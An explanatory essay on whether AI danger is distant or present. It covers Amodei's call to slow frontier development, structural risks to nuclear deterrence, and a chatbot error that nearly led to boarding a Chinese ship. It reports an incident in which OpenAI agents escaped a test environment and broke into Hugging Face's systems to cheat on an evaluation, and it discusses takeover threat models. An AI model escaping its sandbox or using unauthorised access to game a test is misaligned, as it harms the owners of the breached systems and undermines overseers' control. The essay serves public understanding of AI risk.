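# Is the Danger from AI a Distant Possibility or a Present Geopolitical Problem?

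## What do people disagree about when they call AI danger distant or present?

Researchers, officials and critics have argued for more than a decade about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them agree that it can do serious harm but disagree about where the worst harm will come from. Some point to governments, armies and companies, which already use AI to watch people and sift intelligence, while others point to systems that nobody has built yet, which might outwit the people in charge of them. Several of the people who fear future systems expect them within a few years, so the usual labels of "present" and "distant" danger are misleading.

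A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic both build them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In cases of misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone survived it.

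### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

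*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners.

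Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate concerns future models, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that he considers current risks low. In the Chinese news item *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%*, TMTPost reported that his worry comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

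The 10% figure deserves some suspicion. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, separates risk, where past cases yield a known distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases to build one from. Human extinction, unlike a lottery, is a case of uncertainty, so a percentage attached to it expresses how confident one person feels. Gunitsky lists similar estimates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Elon Musk (20%) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10–25%). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they follow the same field and hear one another's estimates. Gunitsky still writes that the consequences are large enough to justify the discussion, even if the odds are minuscule.

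Within days, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a swarm that is similarly misaligned but more capable. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months one could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

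Amodei's plan, which would not halt training, begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's. He immediately committed Anthropic to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects that Amodei is asking to set the pace while running the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

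Other critics thought Amodei and Hubinger were worried about the wrong danger. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) fears that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. He discounts extinction because he thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and because he thinks people would have comparably powerful AI on their side. The first reason is weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into another company's systems but had no scruples about doing so. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would be far more capable, but it does not support Franzen's argument.

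Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, sides with the American intelligence agencies, which he says see AI as magnifying existing threats. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who studies global risk, expressed a similar view at the United Nations. The summary of his remarks in GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026) ties the biggest risks to human choices in the race between the United States and China. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, because the havoc has begun. He also argued that exaggerated talk of what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready.

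People who call AI danger distant or present disagree mostly about questions other than timing. Franzen disputes what a superintelligence would want. Klippenstein doubts that AI adds a new kind of threat. Marcetic blames misplaced trust in weak systems, while Hubinger fears strong ones. Karpf asks who gets to decide. The words "distant" and "present" make all four objections look the same, and they had the same effect on an earlier generation of the debate.

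### Overpopulation on Mars

In the mid-2010s the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on the planet, he said, so nobody can "productively worry" about the problem now. The remark has often been repeated, including in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), in which two researchers then at Oxford and Cambridge examine how work in their field is divided.

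Ng's comparison implies that the problem is far off and that people cannot do useful work on a problem before they meet the conditions in which it arises. A person can accept either claim without the other. Amodei partly agrees with the second. He writes that a slowdown made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them; studying them would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. The models of 2026, by contrast, are in his view an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong. On that view, the conditions Ng considers necessary for useful work now exist. Amodei had also addressed the timing of the danger in January, when SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his judgement that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023.

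Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, named the two camps "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on AI that might one day radically transform the world. By 2020 the camps were on bad terms. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe presentists who called the long-term worries overblown and a distraction, and futurists who thought long-term problems mattered far more than any others.

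### Four dimensions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone compared other researchers' published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that they did not match. Sometimes a single definition used different criteria for the two terms. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by time, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh added another criterion, how certain the issue is.

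The paper divides the disagreement into four dimensions. Capabilities concern whether a researcher studies the effects of current systems or of much more advanced ones. Impacts concern whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. Certainty ranges from well-understood problems to speculative ones. Extremity separates people who care about impacts of every size from people who prioritize the very largest. All four are matters of degree, and they are partly linked, since anyone who looks for the largest impacts has to accept some speculation.

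"Long-term" might refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, and they help explain why a researcher picks a topic. Researchers can work on the same topic for quite different reasons. Prunkl and Whittlestone give three reasons a group might work on today's AI: it wants to help people who are alive now, it believes that advanced AI is remote or unpredictable, or it considers today's problems as serious as any that may follow. News of rapid progress should weaken the second reason but need not affect the other two.

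The scheme's one weakness here is that it puts the date an issue arises and how long its consequences last under a single dimension, impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone count them separately when they first list the meanings that the two words combine. Grouping them mattered little in 2020, when most people who worried about permanent consequences also thought they were a long way off. But in 2026 Hubinger speaks of extinction, which is permanent, within a decade. The table below therefore gives both the start and the duration of each impact.

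| | False AI intelligence report in a crisis | Mass surveillance that entrenches a government | Takeover by a future system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current or slightly better | Well beyond current |
| Impacts | Start within hours; last as long as any war that follows | Start now; last for generations | Start date in dispute, from a few years to never; permanent |
| Certainty | High that such errors occur, low that one starts a war | High that states can watch people, lower that a regime becomes immovable | Low |
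| Extremity | Anything from a scare to a nuclear war | A whole population; existential if it is global and nobody can undo it | Existential |

The false report is the standard example of a present danger. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes a CNN report of 18 September 2026 that an AI-assisted American intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship and "almost started a war". This danger requires no capabilities beyond those AI already has. Its extremity varies, since the same mistake might waste some fuel and cause embarrassment or, between two nuclear powers, kill millions of people. It is also only partly certain. Such errors happen, but how often one would lead to war is a guess of much the same kind as Hubinger's, though historians have some past crises to reason from.

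Surveillance fits neither camp. The technology already exists, so presentists can count it as a present danger. But at worst, a government that can find every opponent early may never lose power, and that effect would unfold over generations, which is a futurist's concern. Prunkl and Whittlestone draw attention to problems of this kind, in which present or slightly improved AI has lasting effects, because the division into two camps hides them. They ask, for example, whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and they focus their own research on such problems because others had neglected them.

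The takeover fits the label "long-term" on three of the four dimensions, because it requires advanced capabilities, is uncertain, and is the most extreme of the three dangers. Its start date may not fit. If Hubinger is right, the takeover could come well before the surveillance state has lasted a generation, so calling it the distant danger may be wrong about timing even though it is right about the technology.

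### Why the argument for existential risk needs no date

An exchange from 2016 shows how arguments about timing can confuse the debate over AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who recount the exchange, think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point.

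Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic. People may at some point build AI that surpasses them in most kinds of thinking. Such a system may be misaligned, and if it is, it may be able to take control and keep it. Nobody knows how much work it will take to prevent this. None of these steps depends on a date, so a survey about when such AI will arrive cannot refute them.

When to start preparing depends on how far off the danger is compared with how long the preparation will take. Suppose that the dangerous system is *T* years away and that learning to control it takes *L* years. Work then has to begin within *T* − *L* years. If *T* is 50 and *L* is 50, it has to begin today, even though the danger is half a century off. If *T* is 10 and *L* is 2, it can wait eight years. Etzioni's survey covered only *T*, but the case for early work depended just as much on *L*.

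The same reasoning gives the other side grounds to avoid overconfidence. Proof that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 would not show that it will be dangerous, because it might turn out easy to align. Franzen expects something like this, and his view can't be refuted by forecasting arrival dates. Short timelines make the question urgent, but they don't strengthen or weaken the other steps of the argument.

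### The two views

Once timing is set aside, people still disagree about the source of the danger that deserves most concern. The structural view is that it comes from how states and institutions use AI now, while the capability view is that it comes from abilities AI has not yet reached. The better defenders of each view would reject its lazy version, which for the structural view dismisses robots as science fiction and for the capability view dismisses today's harms as trivial.

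The strongest case for the structural view starts from the fact that states already have the means of catastrophe, in nuclear arsenals, armies and secret police. Even an unsophisticated AI system could set these in motion if an official trusted it at the wrong moment. A technology that works as designed can also do harm by changing the incentives of rival states for the worse, which scholars call structural risk. Alignment research offers little protection here, because a perfectly aligned surveillance system still does what the secret police ask of it. The structural view also rests on a better kind of evidence than the other side can offer, since investigators can study incidents that have happened and name the institutions responsible.

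The best case for the capability view is that a misaligned system more capable than its overseers would remove a safeguard that limits the damage today. States have misused every powerful technology, and humanity has so far survived each one, in part because the tools had no aims of their own and people could stop using them. On this view, the Hugging Face incident did little damage because the agents could do little, and nothing in their conduct suggests they would have stopped short of a worse outcome if they had been able to cause one. AI abilities are growing fast, and will grow faster if AI does the development work. The first failure of a sufficiently capable system might leave no chance to recover, so waiting for evidence as good as that for the structural view could mean waiting too long.

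The two views compete as rankings, since only one danger can deserve the most concern. But the claims behind the rankings are compatible, and a person can hold both sets of claims. Someone might think a crisis between nuclear powers is the most likely AI catastrophe of the next two years and a takeover the most likely of the next twenty, or rank the first higher on probability and the second higher on stakes. Amodei comes close to doing so. In the essay where he warns of a swarm that seizes the internet, he also warns against leaving AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects the picture of AI risk as a throw of dice with fixed odds.

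Coxon's resignation also fits both views. He fears a catastrophe in which a superintelligence escapes control, which puts him with the capability view, but he blames competition between two companies and between each of them and its rivals abroad, which is central to the structural view. Gunitsky finds the same mixture among governments. He argues that whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, fear of it is already shaping world politics. For example, in the same September, China's minister of state security wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the country's internet regulator warned of frontier models that escape their test environments.

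## How can AI make conflict between states more likely without being misused or breaking down?

The structural view relies on the idea of structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave its standard form in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, such as faked videos for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels cover only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who did the harm or the system that failed. Policymakers then concentrate on that step and write ethical guidelines or punish culprits, although they might have done more good by acting earlier in the chain.

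Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent account of its origins, the European powers' railway timetables for mobilization were so interlocked that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited might be invaded before its army had mobilized. So even leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves had reason to move early, and each early move alarmed the others, even though the railways worked as their planners intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

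They identify a structural cause by asking whether the risk would remain if one person had behaved differently. A terrorist without a motive doesn't attack, and a more careful engineer may prevent a crash. In many other situations, they argue, changing one person's behavior barely changes the risk. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In 1914, for example, a calmer general in one capital would not have changed the mobilization timetables in the others.

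The test works less well for a nuclear crisis, because so few people make the decisions. A leader who refuses to strike first closes off one route to war. But the rival government can observe satellites and missiles, not that refusal, and it also has to plan for the leader's successor. So some of the risk remains after the change of leader, though less than the avalanche comparison suggests.

Incentives also influence how people design AI systems. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

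*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) bases its classification on these two directions of influence. "Antecedent structural causes" are existing pressures that make an AI hazard more likely, as at Uber. With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and shifts power or trust between people and states. Kilian adds "deleterious feedback loops", in which the effects strengthen their own causes. For example, mistrust between the United States and China led to American limits on chip sales, which sped up China's efforts to make its own chips and gave both countries further reason to race. Kilian admits that it can be hard to tell which cause came first.

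### Finding weapons that used to be safe

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after another state attacks it. While both sides have this capability, a first strike is suicidal and neither side needs to hurry in a crisis. States protect these weapons by hiding or hardening them. The United States has missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

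In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, who used to work on technology and security at the White House, described three ways to take this capability away. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences that stop any weapons the other side has left.

AI might help with any of these, but the oldest worry is that it will help find the weapons. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms-control negotiator, argued that ubiquitous sensors and large-scale data analysis were making it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably, perhaps even mobile missiles and submarines. Intelligence agencies probably already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can review. China parades many of its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training a program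 to find them.

Faster analysis helps an attacker more than one might expect. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where a truck is has to bombard the whole area it could have reached. Suppose the truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour. If the last sighting is 30 minutes old, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the sighting is five minutes old, the area is only about 80. The area shrinks with the square of the delay, so information that arrives six times faster cuts the area to bombard by a factor of 36. (Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes both areas smaller.)

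The state that owns the trucks doesn't know whether its rival would ever use this information. To be safe, it may scatter its launchers or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. These precautions protect its ability to retaliate but make it easier to start a war by mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no AI system need take part in the fighting. AI would still raise the risk of war by changing what each side has to fear.

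### A first strike in numbers

A simple calculation shows how better tracking could push a frightened government into attacking. Suppose a state loses 100 if it waits and its rival attacks, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. If it strikes first, it destroys some of the rival's weapons, but the rival retaliates with the rest and the state loses 60. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds 60%. A leader would believe an attack was that likely only in an extremely bad crisis.

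Suppose AI tracking then lets the state destroy more of the rival's weapons on the ground, so that striking first means a loss of only 20. The threshold for striking first falls to 20%. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 30% would previously have waited, because waiting meant an average loss of 30 and striking meant a loss of 60. The same leader now does better by striking, even though the rival has done nothing new and the AI has worked as designed.

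The rival can do this calculation too, which creates the most dangerous form of Kilian's feedback loop. It knows that its opponent now has a lower threshold, so it sends its trucks out of their garages. The opponent sees them leave and raises its estimate of the chance of attack from 15% to 25%. That increase is enough to start a war under the new threshold, though it would not have been under the old one.

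The numbers are only illustrative, and the example assumes that the leader trusts the tracking. If the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that it works, and expects to lose 60 if it doesn't, the average loss from striking is 40 and the threshold rises to 40%. The example also leaves out options besides striking and waiting, such as negotiating or hiding weapons better. And more than two governments may be involved. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a nuclear rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. If the United States used some of its weapons to disarm China, it would have fewer left to face Russia.

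The example also leaves out the people a first strike would kill. During the Cold War, planners expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions, and leaders on both sides had serious humanitarian reservations. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that this restraint could weaken, because more precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. Most of what the example omits makes a first strike less attractive than the example suggests. But unless a leader would refuse to strike first whatever the stakes, better tracking still lowers the threshold for striking, however high it was to begin with.

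### Spying that looks like an attack

A state that fears a cyberattack wants to know what its rival is preparing, and one of the best ways to find out is to break into the rival's networks in advance. If the rival discovers the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to plant something destructive, since both begin with the same break-in. It then has reason to break into the first state's networks too. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report a common worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders. That would add to the pressure to break in early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

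The worst place to discover an intruder is in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. The United States has more than 150 such systems. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, thinks attacking such a network would be very hard. The attacker would probably need to stay inside undetected for a long time, and it couldn't test its software on the real target because the test might look like the start of a nuclear strike. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may order commanders to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

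All this should discourage a government from planning such an attack, but it does little to reassure one that has just found an intruder. That government has minutes or hours to decide what the intruder wanted, and ordinary espionage looks the same as preparation for such an attack. AI could make matters worse without defeating the network. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks AI that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's model Mythos, could help to confuse or delay one, or make its owner trust it less.

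Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. If AI favours defenders, fewer intruders will get in and the dilemma will ease, but it won't disappear, because better defences don't reveal the motives of the intruders who still succeed.

### Less time to decide

Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Two governments that hold this cautious position can still both end up with the weapons, since each only has to believe that the other has begun. A national regulator could order every car company to leave its emergency brakes on, but no authority can give a similar order to rival states.

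Autonomous weapons would also put second-strike forces at risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of rushing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), warns that autonomous weapons could disable command centres and even nuclear weapons especially quickly.

AI could make nuclear war more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide how to respond to an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) presents this as a greater concern than AI ordering a launch, which governments are unlikely to allow. It argues that no political leader would give up so important a decision, and notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to make it. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Hypersonic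 glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce this to less than ten. People in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas proposed. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the frantic early days, and the Americans had time to discard them.

AI outside the nuclear forces can have a similar effect. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that military AI may give commanders less time in a crisis, and that recommendations may bias them towards acting when they can't see the reasoning behind them. Even if the software is usually right, a commander with two minutes to decide can't do much to check its recommendation.

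Hypersonic and stealthy weapons make a surprise attack more likely to succeed because they leave the victim too little time to respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out an optimistic argument that an automated response might deter such an attack, though it notes that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use. Pessimists reply that such systems are highly dangerous in themselves. The optimists may be right that automation makes a single state harder to surprise, but if two opposing states automated their responses, anyone trying to correct a false alarm would have very little time.

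### Can submarines and missile trucks still hide?

Most of the technical evidence is against the tracking mechanism, especially at sea. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that supposedly threaten missile submarines and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improved detection. The improvement was incremental, and Sanchez thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

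In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects these forces to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Passive detection ranges even seem to be shrinking, despite better signal processing. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain close to home, where China and Russia keep their missile submarines, so they are likely to help those countries guard their submarines before they help the United States hunt them.

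Missile trucks are easier to find but cheap to protect. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that simple changes in how crews operate the trucks are enough to protect them today. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, estimated that tracking them by radar from space would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and found that low-cost countermeasures could defeat the system. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy trucks. Faster trucks would also help, because the area an attacker must bombard grows with the square of their speed.

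Pimpale thinks that nuclear weapons have survived because finding and destroying them is expensive, and that AI could remove this protection. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the engineering and the interceptor's price drops to $100,000, defence becomes cheaper than attack. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford to defend itself against retaliation and to deploy large numbers of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines.

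In the illustration, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys. Cheaper satellites also won't find the submarines if Sanchez is right that only passive sonar benefits.

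Pimpale's argument about speed is stronger. Forecasts of 20 safe years assume that defenders can keep up, but navies build slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI accelerated a rival's research enough, the rival might find a weakness long before anyone could redesign the fleet. Outsiders also can't see everything navies are doing. Horowitz (2026), who testified to a US congressional commission about China's undersea drones and its Transparent Oceans initiative, called the conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

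So a disarming strike on a major nuclear power looks out of reach for now, and probably for years. The attacker would have to be nearly certain of finding every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. But officials in Beijing can't count on that scepticism, and any defender can become afraid just by doubting that its weapons would survive. Kilian writes that even a suspected ability to destroy an arsenal could upset deterrence, and Pimpale expects states that merely believe in the threat to expand their arsenals and shorten their decision times.

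Railways illustrate this better than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of them suggests. According to AI Frontiers, people before 1914 believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage, and this belief helped push countries quickly into war. Both actually favoured the defender. Research like Sanchez's can therefore make the world safer, but only if governments on both sides believe it.

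### Help for defenders and inspectors

AI could also make war less likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings and a more resilient deterrent among the possible benefits. In the first-strike example, better warning would change *p* rather than the threshold. If the threshold stayed at 20%, a leader who feared a 30% chance of attack might lower that estimate to 5% and wait after sensors showed that the alarm was false.

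Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train AI on, so it is hard to know how far to trust AI in nuclear weapons systems. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may bring both false alarms and missed attacks. It adds that states may keep integrating AI anyway because they hope for an advantage.

AI might also help inspectors check that states keep their arms-control promises, for instance by counting launchers in satellite images. But a system that can track every launcher for an inspector could also track them for a targeting officer. Inspectors also have fewer promises to check than before. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports.

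*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a different kind of assurance: safeguards in computing hardware that would help a state show that its AI projects will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would address the fear directly, but the state has to want to give the assurance. Pimpale doubts that a country with a large lead would sign a treaty that benefits only the country behind it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful, and point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences during the Cold War. However, neither country had a decisive lead to give up.

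### Is "structural" too broad to test?

Some researchers who accept the mechanisms dislike the label "structural risk". Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that "structural" describes a way of looking at risks, not a separate group of them. Anyone can look at any risk this way, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, for instance, was partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives. Clarke later came to think the category mostly adds confusion. Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

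Kilian concedes that structural risks are hard to separate from others and are clearer as a perspective, and reports that some researchers regard most AI risks as inherently structural. That claim does little to support the structural view. If nearly every risk has structural causes, so does a takeover by a misaligned system, and calling a risk structural doesn't show that today's institutions are the greater danger.

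Researchers also disagree about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects that the word "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like nobody's fault. Shah has a point, since the Uber engineers did switch off the brake, even though they were under pressure.

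The separate mechanisms are much easier to test than the label. If AI is exposing submarines, navies should be detecting them at greater distances, but Stefanick's evidence on passive sonar suggests the reverse. If fear of detection alone is enough to make conflict more likely, states would move towards launch on warning when a rival's sensors improve, even while their own submarines stay hidden. And if the cybersecurity dilemma is as dangerous as its theorists think, governments that find foreign spies in their military networks would sometimes respond with more than a protest.

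## What harm between states has AI already done?

The most often cited incident is the near miss over a Chinese ship. In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, a false report circulated in the American military that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The error came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people who knew about the episode.

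### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work.

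The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report closely only just before the operation, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and one other source said military planes were in the air. Only one source said the report "almost started a war", the most quoted phrase in the story.

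Nobody outside the government seems to know which model the analyst used. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial chatbot or a government system. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) notes that older, cheaper chatbots invent things more often than recent frontier models, which still make errors. A better model might have got the cargo right if the analyst used an old chatbot, but the military can't fix the problem by upgrading if the analyst was already using one of the best available.

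Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter cites the public reporting, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes the failure. The evidence is therefore one careful news story with several anonymous sources who broadly agree, which is enough to believe the outline but not every detail.

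Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake before chatbots existed. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. The two countries did not come close to war over it, so "almost started a war" seems slightly overstated. But China had agreed to that inspection, and boarding a ship by force during a war, without warning Beijing, would have been much more dangerous.

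AI seems to have made the 2026 mistake easier to commit and harder to notice. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and follow a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. Neither group studied this analyst, but an officer will probably ask where a vague rumour came from, and may not ask the same about a tidy report in the usual format.

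According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them. Schuler adds that each organization picks its own systems and safety procedures. We can't infer from one error that officials caught how many they missed. The senators want the inspectors general to look for other failures in AI-assisted targeting that nobody has disclosed.

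Competition with China helps to explain the haste. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in military AI in case it has to fight China one day. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a strategy to speed up adoption and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Kilian would call this pressure an antecedent structural cause. Faster adoption was meant to prepare the United States for a war with China, but it may have brought a clash nearer.

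### Venezuela, Iran and the break with Anthropic

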